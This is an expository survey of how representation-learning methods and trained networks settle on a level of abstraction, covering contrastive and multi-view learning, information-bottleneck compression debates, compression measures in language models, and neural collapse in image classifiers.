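Researchers who train a network on unlabelled photographs usually create the observations themselves. They make two altered copies of each photograph and train the network to represent the copies alike. Their choice of alterations determines which details the copies share.

### Matching altered copies

In contrastive learning, the network sees one copy and has to pick out its partner from K candidates, the rest of which come from other photographs. An encoder turns each copy into a list of numbers, and a score h measures how well two lists match. The loss is the average of

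−log₂ [e^h(x1, x2) / Σ e^h(x1, x′)], summed over the K candidates x′.

*What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2020) explains that log₂ K minus this loss is a lower bound on I(X1;X2), so training encourages the network to keep what the copies share. The bound cannot exceed log₂ K, which is 8 bits for 256 candidates, so a network that can already reliably find the partner gains almost nothing by keeping more.

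Typical alterations crop the picture at random, flip it and distort its colours. If the colours change at random, a robin's orange breast doesn't help the network match two copies of the same picture, so training does little to make the network represent it. But the copies may still share the bird's pose or the fence behind it, which have nothing to do with the kind of animal. The resulting level of abstraction is closer to "this particular photograph", without the details that the alterations destroy, than to "bird" or "robin".

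Tian and colleagues tested this with videos of a handwritten digit moving across a background photograph. One view was a run of frames, and the other was a single image made to match a later frame in the digit, its position, the background, or some combination of these. After training, they froze the network and fitted a linear classifier or position estimator to its output. With ten digits and ten classes of background, guessing either one gives an error rate of about 90%.

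| What the observations shared | Digit errors | Background errors | Error in position (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |

The first three rows show that the network mostly learned the factor that the observations shared. The last row is more worrying for a redundancy criterion, because the network no longer learned the digit once the background was also shared, even though the digit was as redundant as before. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background carries more bits and serves as a shortcut. The common part would include all three factors, so contrastive training can capture much less than the views share.

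They concluded that the best pair of observations shares exactly the information that the later task needs. If Y is the answer to the task and X the original image, their ideal is

I(X1;Y) = I(X2;Y) = I(X1;X2) = I(X;Y).

When the image determines Y, all four quantities equal H(Y). Each observation then determines Y, and Y accounts for everything the observations share, so Y meets the ideal exactly when it is an exact natural latent.

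Real alterations can only approach this. When the observations were two patches of one photograph, accuracy on a later classification task was highest when the patches were a moderate distance apart. Closer patches shared too much irrelevant detail, and more distant ones shared too little information. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a stronger set of alterations gave 73.0% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR, a standard contrastive method.

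Tian and colleagues also trained a network to choose the observations by splitting an image's colour information in two. Without labels, the network usually removed too much of what the two parts shared. With 5,000 labelled images to indicate what mattered, accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 81.5% for an ordinary split into red and green-blue. Choosing the observations therefore looks much like choosing the relevance variable in the information bottleneck.

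### Removing what the views do not share

*Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Federici, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) treats information found in only one of two observations as superfluous. Each observation has an encoder that assigns probabilities to a label T. Training increases the mutual information between the two encoders' labels and penalises the average KL divergence between p(t | x1) and p(t | x2), in both directions.

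The penalty is at least as large as I(T;X1 | X2), which is one of the two redundancy errors for soft latents. This error is the average divergence between p(t | x1) and the best forecast of T from x2. The second encoder's forecast from x2 can't be better than the best one, so the penalty can't be smaller than this average. If T keeps everything that X1 reveals about X2, its mediation error is zero. The method therefore searches for something close to a soft natural latent, and the weight on the penalty determines which error matters more. For the two reports, a heavy penalty leaves only the family, and a light enough one also admits an unreliable species label.

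The method assumes multi-view redundancy, which means that each observation alone contains everything the pair reveals about the later task Y:

I(X1;Y | X2) = I(X2;Y | X1) = 0.

To see why this makes it safe to discard the rest, let T be computed from X1. Two applications of the chain rule give

I(X1;Y | T) ≤ I(X1;X2 | T) + I(X1;Y | X2).

The left side is the information about Y that T loses. The first term on the right is zero if T keeps everything that X1 reveals about X2, and the second is zero by assumption, so T loses nothing.

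A year later, *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proved that this kind of training can recover the shared information exactly. The proof assumes that each image is a smooth, invertible function of its content, which the alterations leave unchanged, and its style, which the alterations can change. If an encoder gives both copies the same output and spreads its outputs as evenly as possible over their range, then its output is an invertible function of the content, given enough data and some conditions on how the style varies.

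The theorem guarantees recovery of the content only as a block. If the content is a bird's shape and size, the output determines both and contains nothing about the style, but no single number in it need represent size. This is the continuous counterpart of the result that the common part is unique up to relabelling. The theorem also allows the content and style to depend on each other, as when robins tend to appear on lawns.

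The alterations still define the content, so a feature they never change counts as content even if nobody cares about it. Assuming invertibility also excludes a common problem with random cropping. Crops of a robin photograph and a crow photograph may both show only grass. Such crops connect the two birds in the graph that defines the common part, so "robin" and "crow" end up in one cell. Contrastive training can still separate them because occasional mistakes add little to its loss.

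Two encoders can agree even when the observations share nothing. Encoders that always output the same constant agree perfectly, so these methods need a term that spreads the outputs out. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* warns more generally that flexible transformations can produce spurious agreement. For example, a large enough network could memorise which training images belong together and give each pair its own label, so the agreement must also hold on new pairs.

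### Keeping shared and private information apart

The Gács–Körner variational autoencoder of Kleinman and colleagues keeps the information that contrastive learning discards, but stores it separately. A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder turns an input into probabilities for a set of latents, and the decoder reconstructs the input from them. In this version, each observation has private latents, and both observations contribute to a set of shared ones. The loss adds up

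- the error in reconstructing both observations,
- λ times the divergence between the two observations' probabilities for the shared latents,
- a small charge for each bit in the shared latents,
- a larger charge for each bit in the private latents.

The second item makes the posterior probabilities match, which keeps private information out of the shared latents. The last two penalties encourage the network to put shared information in the shared latents, because it is penalized less there. During training, the shared latents come from one observation's encoder or the other's at random, so the network must be able to infer them from either observation alone.

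Kleinman and colleagues prove that a flexible enough network will recover the common part, again only as a block. The proof assumes a penalty of zero on shared bits and below 1 on private bits. The experiments used penalties of 0.1 and 10, which the proof doesn't cover, so the evidence that the method works in practice is experimental.

In the main test, each pair of images showed a coloured object in a room. The object's size and shape and the viewing angle were the same in both images, while the three colours varied independently. The table shows how many bits about each factor a classifier could extract from the latents.

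| Factor | Same in both images | Bits in the factor | Bits in shared latents | Bits in private latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor colour | no | 3.32 | −0.01 | 3.31 |
| Wall colour | no | 3.32 | −0.02 | 3.31 |
| Object colour | no | 3.32 | −0.03 | 3.31 |
| Size | yes | 3.00 | 2.73 | 0.19 |
| Shape | yes | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.37 |
| Viewing angle | yes | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.19 |

The small negative numbers arise because the method estimates a lower bound. The separation is nearly complete. The network's own measure of the information in the shared latents is much less accurate. It gives 15.0 bits, although the three shared factors contain only 8.9 bits in total. Kleinman and colleagues note that this measure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true common information.

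These images are also an easy case for choosing a level. The private colours are independent of each other and of everything else, so the shared factors are an exact natural latent, and all the criteria select them. The test shows that a network can find a common part in images when there is a clear one, but not which level the network would learn from data like the two reports, where the criteria give different answers.

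A second test used pairs of handwritten digits of the same class, each rotated by a random amount. The shared latents mostly represented the class, and the private ones the rotation and stroke thickness. A contrastive network trained on the same pairs also learned the class, but its output contained no usable information about the rotation. In a third test, the observations were two frames of a short animation, and the estimated common information generally fell as the time between the frames increased.

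### Evidence against keeping only what is shared

Discarding the rotation is harmless if the later task is to name the digit, but not if it is to straighten the picture. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) argued in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* that this is a general weakness of contrastive learning. By their theorem, the smallest representation of X1 that keeps all of X1's information about X2 loses exactly I(X1;Y | X2) bits about a later task Y, which is the relevant information that only X1 contains.

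The word "exactly" depends on the assumption that this smallest representation contains nothing private to X1. By the double Markov lemma, that is possible only if the two observations have an exact natural latent. In the two-report example, this representation is the species in the first report. It loses nothing when the later task is to name that species, but the theorem predicts a loss of 0.47 bits. In general, I(X1;Y | X2) is only the largest possible loss, by the same inequality that justifies the method of Federici and colleagues.

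The experiments are stronger evidence. Wang, Guo and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with and without a requirement that the original image can be reconstructed from the representation. They then fitted linear classifiers to several other collections. On CIFAR-10 itself, accuracy was 85.8% with or without the requirement. On the other collections, the requirement raised accuracy from 42.8% to 54.2% for flowers, from 29.5% to 33.7% for textures, and from 8.9% to 10.9% for bird species. The gains were smaller when they trained on the much larger ImageNet, such as from 93.5% to 94.5% for flowers.

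Longer training made the problem worse, as SimCLR's average accuracy on the other collections fell when training increased from 100 to 600 passes through the data. Adding Federici and colleagues' penalty changed little, which suggests that contrastive learning had already removed most of the private information. Requiring the representation to keep too much detail about the original image also reduced accuracy, presumably because it brought in noise.

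Reconstruction also helped a network trained on labels, raising its accuracy on flowers from 46.1% to 49.1%. Any criterion that discards detail before the later tasks are known, not just redundancy, may therefore discard something those tasks need.

Several recent methods drop the assumption of multi-view redundancy. In *Towards Comprehensive Information-theoretic Multi-view Learning*, Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025) first approximate the common part with a shared representation that has high entropy and lies close to every observation's encoding. They then compress it using an information bottleneck, with the task's labels as the relevance variable. They also train a private representation for each observation with its own bottleneck, and penalize overlap between the representations.

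They tested the method on six collections. One contained satellite photographs of 21 kinds of land, and the observations were three standard numerical descriptions of each photograph. The full method reached 74.1% accuracy. This fell to 65.9% without the part of the loss that trains the shared representation and to 63.9% without the part that trains the private ones. For photographs of 12 kinds of animal, accuracy fell from 44.7% to 35.0% without the shared part and to 37.7% without the private part. Both kinds of information helped, and which helped more depended on the collection.

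The comparison with older methods is less clear. The method of Federici and colleagues scored 43.0% on the satellite photographs, but it learns its representation without labels, while the new method uses them throughout. DCP, which Shi and colleagues list among the methods that rely on the redundancy assumption, scored 73.4%, and its gap from the new method is well within the variation between runs. Another method, which separates shared from private information, scored only 32.1%, so dropping the assumption evidently doesn't guarantee better results.

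*Structured Latent Modeling for Supervised Multimodal Information Decomposition* (2026) makes the redundancy assumption more precise by separating it from the assumption that the observations are independent given the answer Y. Researchers often combine the two, but the second says only that Y is a mediator. If Y is the species in the first report, the two reports are independent given Y but not redundant, because the first provides 2 bits about Y and the second only 1.53.

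*RePercENT* (2026) extends the redundancy assumption to any number of observations, each of which must be nearly sufficient for the task on its own. Its representations describe what each pair of observations shares, which resembles a condensation with latents for pairs. *Adaptive Disentangled Representation Learning for Incomplete Multi-View Multi-Label Classification* (2026) also has separate channels for shared and private information, and is designed for data with some observations and labels missing.

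Others keep the assumption because they have nothing better to guide training without labels. *No Data Wasted* (2025) uses both shared and private latents, but adds a penalty adapted from Federici and colleagues and makes its predictions from the shared latents. Without the penalty, a model trained only to reconstruct its data may ignore a shared factor that explains little of the data, such as a small bird in a large landscape. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) also assumes that any one observation is enough for the later task, but acknowledges the assumption's known limits and calls it an "idealized principle".

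### The redundancy bottleneck

If the task is known, one can ask for information that is both relevant to it and available from every source. Suppose someone reads one of the two reports, chosen at random, and passes on a message T. Let S indicate which report they read, and let Y be the target, the thing the message should help to predict. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Partial information decomposition*, looks for the message that reveals most about Y without revealing the source to someone who already knows Y:

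maximise I(T;Y | S), subject to I(T;S | Y) ≤ R.

R is the number of bits that may leak about the source. As with the ordinary bottleneck, one can replace the limit with a price and maximise

I(T;Y | S) − (1/β) I(T;S | Y).

At R = 0, the result is a measure called Blackwell redundancy. A message then has to be one that a reader of either report could imitate, if necessary by adding random errors. For the two reports, its value depends on the target:

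| Target Y | Redundancy with no leakage, in bits |
|---|---|
| The family | 1 |
| The species in the first report | 1.53 |
| Both reports together | 1 |
| An injury that only the first report records | 0 |

When the target Y is the species, a reader of the first report can imitate the second by naming the wrong sibling one time in ten. The message then has the same error rate whichever report it came from, and provides all 1.53 bits that the second report contains about the species. When Y is both reports together, someone who knows Y knows both reports, so avoiding leakage requires p(t | x1) = p(t | x2) for every pair that can occur. This is the soft condition of Kleinman and colleagues, so the best message is the common part, which is the family.

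The species message is not a redundant latent in the earlier sense. If two people independently construct it, one from each report, their messages will relate to the species in the same way but name different species 18% of the time. In Kolchinsky's example, two independent fair coins have no common part and no mutual information, yet each provides 0.31 bits about whether both landed heads, and all of this counts as redundant.

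Plotting the largest I(T;Y | S) against R gives the redundancy bottleneck curve. It starts at the Blackwell redundancy and ends at the average information that the sources provide about the target. The curve never falls, and its slope never increases. In another of Kolchinsky's examples, one source copies a fair coin and the other is unrelated to it. The curve starts at 0 bits and reaches its maximum, an average of 0.5 bits, when 0.31 bits leak.

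When the target is both reports together, the curve starts at 1 bit. Passing on the species named in whichever report one has read raises this to 2 bits. The recipient can then tell which report the message came from only when the reports differ, which happens one time in ten, so the leakage is 0.1 bits. The family and the species are therefore two points on one curve, and the permitted leakage determines the level of abstraction.

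Allowing some leakage also removes the exact common part's sensitivity to rare errors. If the second reporter gets the family wrong one time in a million, the redundancy with no leakage drops from 1 bit to 0, but a message giving the family still provides 1 bit and leaks only about a millionth of a bit. Kolchinsky proves that for any R above zero, the curve changes continuously with the probabilities.

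With more than two sources, the curve also helps show which ones provide the same information. Kolchinsky considered four sources that report the outcome of a fair coin flip with error rates of 10%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The last carries no information, so the redundancy of all four is zero. As the permitted leakage grows, the first three initially contribute equally. The third stops at 0.28 bits, all the information it has, while the first two continue to contribute equally, up to 0.53 bits each. This identifies the two best sources as a group without a search through every subset. The iterative algorithm that computes the curve is similar to the one for the ordinary bottleneck, and can also stop at a local optimum.

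The redundancy bottleneck adds a requirement to each of the older criteria. Unlike the ordinary bottleneck, it can exclude relevant facts that only one source supplies, such as the injury. Unlike the common part, it does not reward shared facts that are unrelated to the target, such as the watermark on two images from the same website. It doesn't remove the watermark, however, because including it in the message reveals nothing about the source and so leaves the score unchanged. Getting the shortest message requires a separate penalty for length. The method also needs the choices that both older criteria need, so its user must specify the target, the division into sources, the permitted leakage and a weight for each source.

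## How much of their input trained networks discard

Multi-view methods discard detail because their training loss penalises keeping it. Most networks are trained without such a penalty, only to predict a label or the next word. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that these networks still end up solving a bottleneck problem. If so, ordinary training would set a level of abstraction by itself, and measuring how much information each layer keeps might reveal that level.

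### Fitting and compression

Each layer of a network computes its output T from the layer before. The information T carries about the input, I(X;T), therefore cannot increase with depth, and neither can the information it carries about the correct label, I(T;Y). Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested plotting I(T;Y) against I(X;T), so that each layer is a point on what they called the information plane. They expected the layers of a well-trained network to approach the bottleneck curve.

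Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested this on a problem with a known minimal sufficient statistic. The input was a pattern of yes-or-no values at 12 points on a sphere, and the label depended only on features that rotation doesn't change. The 4,096 equally likely patterns have an entropy of 12 bits. They fall into 64 groups of rotated copies, so a layer could keep 6 bits or fewer about the input without losing any information about the label.

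Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained 50 small networks from different random starting weights. The units used the tanh function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. To estimate how much information each layer held about the input and the label, they divided this range into 30 bins and treated outputs in the same bin as identical. During the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the next several thousand passes, the layers lost information about the input and ended close to the bottleneck curve.

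Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using small random samples of the data. They also thought compression largely explained why deep networks do well on new data. But compression did not always help in their experiments. When the networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label.

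### The dispute over compression

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with ReLU units in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. These units are more common in practice; they output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The estimated information about the input rose throughout training.

A single unit is enough to explain the difference. Suppose a tanh unit multiplies a standard normal input by a weight w. With 30 bins, its output appears to carry the following information about the input:

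| Weight w | Estimated information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.15 |

When the weight is large, nearly every tanh output falls in the bins next to −1 and 1. Weights usually grow during training, so the estimate first rises and then falls. But the exact output still determines the input at every weight in the table, because tanh is invertible. A ReLU unit puts half of the inputs into the bin at zero, and its positive outputs spread over more bins as the weight grows.

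Saxe and colleagues also found that compression did not require randomness in training, since tanh networks compressed just as much when each update used the whole dataset. Compression did not reliably accompany good performance on new data. Some tanh networks compressed but still overfitted, and some linear networks did well on new data without compressing.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explained that the earlier experiments had measured clustering rather than loss of information. In a network without internal randomness, layers of units like tanh lose no information about the input for almost any choice of weights. I(X;T) therefore equals H(X) for a finite set of inputs and is infinite for continuous inputs. In the experiment with 4,096 patterns, the true value was 12 bits in every layer throughout training. The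 binned estimate fell because patterns with the same label moved closer together and began to share bins.

Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks with a little random noise added to each unit, so that the information a layer carries about the input would be a meaningful quantity. In these networks, that information fell when the representations clustered. A constraint on the weights that prevented tight clusters almost eliminated this compression, and accuracy on new data was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. In a network that classified handwritten digits, nearly all of 10,000 images had different codes in every layer, even when each unit's output was sorted into only two bins. But in the last two layers, images of the same digit were clearly closer together than images of different digits.

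Later studies also found compression in some ReLU networks. A review of this literature, cited in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026), concluded that the results depend heavily on the estimator.

An experiment by Saxe and colleagues is more informative about levels of abstraction than the argument over total information. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the answer. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, but total information about the input did not fall, so measuring only the total would have missed that the network had become selective.

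### Expansion and compression in language models

The same difficulty arises with language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, different prompts produce different hidden states (the lists of numbers computed at each layer), and gives a method for recovering the exact prompt from them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets all of these conditions, so the only obstacle to recovering its input is the amount of computation required. A claim that such a model compresses its input must therefore refer to something coarser than exact information.

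Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, used a coarser measure that is cheap enough for large models. It has three steps:

1. Scale each hidden state to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Compare it with 100 random directions, and convert the similarities into probabilities that add up to one.
3. Average these probabilities over all tokens and compute the entropy. Then subtract the average entropy among tokens that have the same label.

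The result is the information that a label provides about which of the 100 directions is drawn with those probabilities. Conklin and colleagues divide it by its maximum, log₂ 100 (about 6.6 bits), and average over the layers. In the simplest version, the input label X is the current token and the output label Y is the next one. Other versions use windows of two, three or four tokens on each side.

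They applied this to OLMo2, a family of language models whose developers publish copies saved during training, using 10,000 samples of web text. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about both labels rose early in training. As the model's prediction error levelled off, information about the current token fell while information about the next token held steady. With windows of three or four tokens, both quantities fell in the later phase, perhaps because the text before a point and the text after it have much the same statistics. The pattern was similar when they used 50 directions instead of 100, or text from two other sources.

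The 32-billion-parameter model behaved like the 7-billion one. The 1-billion model expanded but then fluctuated without much compression, as did a 1.7-billion model from another family. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion parameters compress poorly. However, in a third family, Pythia, the 1.4-billion model compressed better than the 6.9-billion one, which was still expanding late in training. Pythia models train on far less text, so the threshold probably depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters.

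Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 models from six families, using average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Z stands for the hidden states.

| Measure | Rank correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token, I(X;Z) | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token, I(Y;Z) | 0.08 |
| The ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two answers people preferred | 0.76 |

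The ratio did not predict how well models followed instructions (correlation 0.07), but information about preferences did (0.39). These correlations are useful because none of the measures requires the benchmark questions. The token measures come from ordinary web text, and the preference measure comes from a separate collection of paired answers. The correlations don't show that compression causes good performance, and the 47 models provide less evidence than 47 unrelated models would, because models in the same family have much in common.

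### What the ratio measures

Conklin and colleagues call the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) "optimality" and interpret a value of 1 as lying on the bottleneck curve. If Z depends on Y only through X, the ratio cannot exceed 1, and by the double Markov lemma it equals 1 only if Z carries no information about X beyond the common part of X and Y. Requiring a ratio of 1 is therefore a redundancy criterion, because it lets Z keep only information that the input and the output each determine on their own.

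In the two-report example, with the first report as input and the second as output, the family scores 1 and the species scores 1.53/2, or 0.77. Both are optimal for the bottleneck, at different values of β, so a lower ratio can mean that a representation is finer rather than wasteful. A label that gives the family for one animal in a hundred and is otherwise blank also scores 1, even though it contains very little information.

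Conklin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the line I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) is generally a looser bound than the true bottleneck curve. They use the line because they could not compute the curve for vocabularies of more than about 50,000 tokens. They assume that the curve follows the line until Z contains everything X and Y share, which holds only when X and Y have an exact natural latent, and neighbouring words almost certainly don't. Thousands of different words can follow "the", and many of those can also follow "a" or "some", so chains of possible pairs connect most of the vocabulary and leave little or no common part. The best possible representation of a token would then score below 1.

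Applying the redundancy argument to these measurements raises a further problem, because the labels cover at most four tokens on each side, while Z depends on the whole preceding context. In "The bird on the lawn was a", the current token "a" helps little in predicting the next word, but the earlier words help a lot. Z can therefore contain information about Y that did not come through X. For example, it might contain one bit about the current token that is irrelevant to the next, and one bit about the next token that comes from earlier words. The ratio would then be 1 even though the two bits are unrelated. The ratio could even exceed 1, as it does in a few of the estimates with four-token windows. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to sparse data and to how close the models are to the line.

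Using the whole context as X would make the assumption true but the exact ratio useless. A hidden state that determines the context has I(X;Z) = H(X) and I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y), so the ratio would be I(X;Y)/H(X) at every stage of training. The expansion and compression that Conklin and colleagues observed must therefore be changes in the broad arrangement of the hidden states. The highest value they report for the current token in any open model is 0.15, or about 1 bit, although exact hidden states would identify the token completely. Like the binned estimates, the measure describes how the hidden states cluster more than how much information the model has discarded.

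### Detail that survives

Two studies from October 2026 looked for details that a network might be expected to drop. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed a picture to three models that accept images and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as "is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to infer other facts about the picture from the model's hidden states or from its logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens. The two highest logits usually belonged to "yes" and "no".

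The table gives the probes' accuracy for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B. The first two rows are for computer-generated scenes and the third is for ordinary photographs.

| Fact to infer | Guessing | Hidden states | Two highest logits | Several hundred highest logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in the question | 12% | 85% | 14% | 85% |
| Size of that object | 50% | 89% | 56% | 87% |
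| Whether the photograph contains a person, when the question is about something else | 50% | 94% | 50% | 92% |

The question often mentions the colour or size, which makes those attributes easier to infer, but the probes also did better than chance on attributes the question left out. From the hidden states, they estimated the number of other objects in a scene with an average error of 0.6, compared with 2.0 for guessing. So the hidden states kept more information about the picture than the one bit the model needed for its answer. Only the two highest logits came close to containing just that bit.

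This is strong evidence against compression to the answer of a single question, but weaker evidence against the bottleneck theory as a whole, because the relevance variable could be everything the model might later have to say about the picture, including answers to follow-up questions. Fedzechkina and colleagues make a similar point and leave open what the right target would be for a general-purpose model. If almost any fact might be relevant later, the bottleneck predicts little compression, and the theory becomes hard to test. The probes also show only that the information is available, not that the model uses it.

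Spiridonov and colleagues measured how much of a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output. For each layer of nine image classifiers, they used 40,000 images to fit a linear formula that reconstructs small patches of the input, then tested it on 8,000 other images. They report R², the fraction of the variation between patches that the reconstruction captures. Among layers that combine neighbouring positions in the image, R² fell from close to 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last in seven of the networks. In the other two, R² was still 0.66 and 0.79 in the last of these layers.

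Much of the loss comes from the architecture, so this result is weaker evidence than it first seems that networks discard more with depth. The best predictor of R² was the number of independent directions of variation in the input divided by the number of outputs of the layer. Layers with more outputs than directions had an R² close to 1 at any depth. When Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones, they found that the effect of training on R² varied from network to network. When they trained a layer of the same width specifically to allow reconstruction, it nearly always had a higher R² than the original, so width alone doesn't account for the loss.

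These scores understate what a network retains. More flexible formulas recovered more wherever a layer had a real bottleneck. R² also gives most weight to the largest variations in a patch, which may not be the most informative. Several of the networks also have connections that carry a layer's input around it, so later layers can still receive what that layer drops.

### A different definition of complexity

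Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, responded to the dispute by replacing I(X;T). Their theory is based on synergy, which is information that several input features provide only in combination. For N input features, the new complexity term is the average over i of

½ [I(Xᵢ;Q) + I(X₋ᵢ;Q)],

where Xᵢ is one feature and X₋ᵢ is all the others. Q combines the network's prediction with the correct label, and gives more weight to pairs that occur together more often than chance.

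With this term, Westphal and colleagues found a compression phase in networks with each of the five types of unit they tried, including ReLU, whereas the standard measure showed one only for tanh. They also found compression in image classifiers of various depths. They still used bins, but a second estimator gave similar results.

The new term restores the compression phase by measuring a different quantity, which is defined using only the inputs and the final prediction, not the hidden layers. Westphal and colleagues prove that their objective is an upper bound on the original one, assuming the network predicts every training label correctly, so that Q is the label. Under that assumption, however, the complexity term depends only on the data and is the same for every such network, whatever its hidden layers keep.

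The term also reverses the redundancy criterion. In the example of the imaginary thrushes and crows, one observer records family and sex, and the other records family and bill length. If the label is the family, which both observers know, the complexity is 1 bit. If the label is the species within the family, which neither observer can tell alone, the complexity is 0. A theory that penalizes shared information may help explain how networks combine features, but the penalty would not lead networks to the concepts that natural latents pick out.

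Designers can also force a network to compress by giving it a narrow layer. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained a recurrent network to predict ten-dimensional signals that came from three-dimensional systems. The network could predict systems it had never seen only with an added bottleneck layer. It performed best when this layer had ten units, the same as the number of input dimensions, although the representation it learned was close to three-dimensional. The main recurrent part of the network was fixed, so the added layer also gave the network a representation it could learn, which may have helped as much as the layer's narrowness.

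### From bits to levels

Even a perfectly accurate measurement of I(X;T) would not identify a level of abstraction. If a layer keeps one bit about four equally likely species, that bit might identify the family or a grouping that cuts across the families. If it keeps two bits, it determines both the family and the species, but I(X;T) does not measure which distinction is more prominent.

Adding noise to a unit's output can reveal how prominent a distinction is. Suppose the output is 0 for a robin, 0.1 for a song thrush, 1 for a crow and 1.1 for a jay. Without noise, it carries 2 bits about the species. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 hardly changes this. With a standard deviation of 0.2, only about 1 bit remains, nearly all of it about the family, and with a standard deviation of 1, about 0.16 bits remain. At noise levels around 0.2, the unit therefore represents the family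 and little else. Binning the output has a similar effect, and Goldfeld and colleagues note that different bin sizes reveal clusters at different levels of detail.

The choice of noise is partly arbitrary. If the unit's output were a hundred times larger and the next layer divided it by a hundred, the network would make the same predictions, but noise of 0.2 would no longer blur the species. Saxe and colleagues give a similar example with linear networks. A less arbitrary choice is the most noise that the rest of the network can tolerate. On new images, Goldfeld and colleagues' digit classifier made about 50 errors without noise, 51 at a noise level of 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5. A distinction that disappears at 0.1 therefore matters little to that network's performance, even if the exact outputs preserve it.

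A more direct method is to measure information about particular distinctions, as Saxe and colleagues did for relevant and irrelevant inputs. For the animals, one would estimate how much information a layer carries about the family, and separately how much it carries about the species once the family is known. This can show that a layer represents families clearly and species only faintly, but someone has to specify the families and species first.

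## Coarse and fine categories in trained networks

Researchers can train a network on labels at one level of abstraction and then check whether its hidden states also distinguish categories at another. If every robin and crow in the training data is labeled "bird", any difference in how the network represents them must come from the images. These experiments reveal more about levels of abstraction than estimates of total information do.

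### Classifiers and their labels

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that image classifiers settle on the level of their labels if training goes on long enough. They trained 480 networks, using three architectures and seven collections of images, for 300 or 350 passes through the data. This was well past the point at which the networks stopped making mistakes on the training images. In this late phase, the last layer before the answer changed in four ways, which they call neural collapse:

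- Outputs for images of the same class converged to a single point, the class mean.
- The class means became equally far from their overall average and from one another.
- The weights that compute each class's score lined up with that class's mean.
- The network's answer became the class with the nearest mean.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1). For a network that classifies four species, the cosine would be −1/3 for every pair, so the robin would be as far from the song thrush as from the crow. The species would still determine the family, but noise would blur the grouping by family exactly as much as a grouping that puts the robin with the crow. Complete collapse therefore makes the categories used as labels stand out and hides both finer and coarser ones.

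The mathematical criteria also select the label here, since a single correct label for each image is an exact natural latent.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether networks really discard everything finer. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, pairing airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the five merged labels until it made no mistakes on the training images and the usual measures indicated neural collapse. To see whether the original classes had survived, they took four steps:

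1. Reduce the last layer's outputs to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps near neighbours together.
2. Split each merged class into two clusters, without using the original labels.
3. Train a linear classifier on the last layer's outputs to predict these clusters.
4. Match the clusters to the original classes and test the classifier on new photographs.

The classifier was right more than 93% of the time, about as often as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The two clusters in a merged class were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data. The measures of collapse did not reveal these clusters because the measures compare the scatter within a class with the distance between classes, and even a very small scatter can have a clear structure.

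This is good evidence that the network kept a distinction its labels did not require. It does not show that ten classes fit the network better than five or twenty, because Yang and colleagues specified two clusters for each merged class.

The reverse experiment split each original class at random to make 20 labels. Early in training, the outputs moved towards ten clusters, and traces of this grouping remained at the end. In both experiments, the outputs reflected the structure of the images before they reflected the labels.

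### When fine distinctions disappear

If dogs and airplanes are merged into one class, a network probably has to learn to recognise each, because they look so different. Related classes are a harder test of whether a network separates the classes that were merged. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, each of which contains five related classes. The network mixed bicycles with motorcycles but separated them from buses, pickup trucks and trains. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. When they merged the 100 classes at random instead, the network separated the original classes much better.

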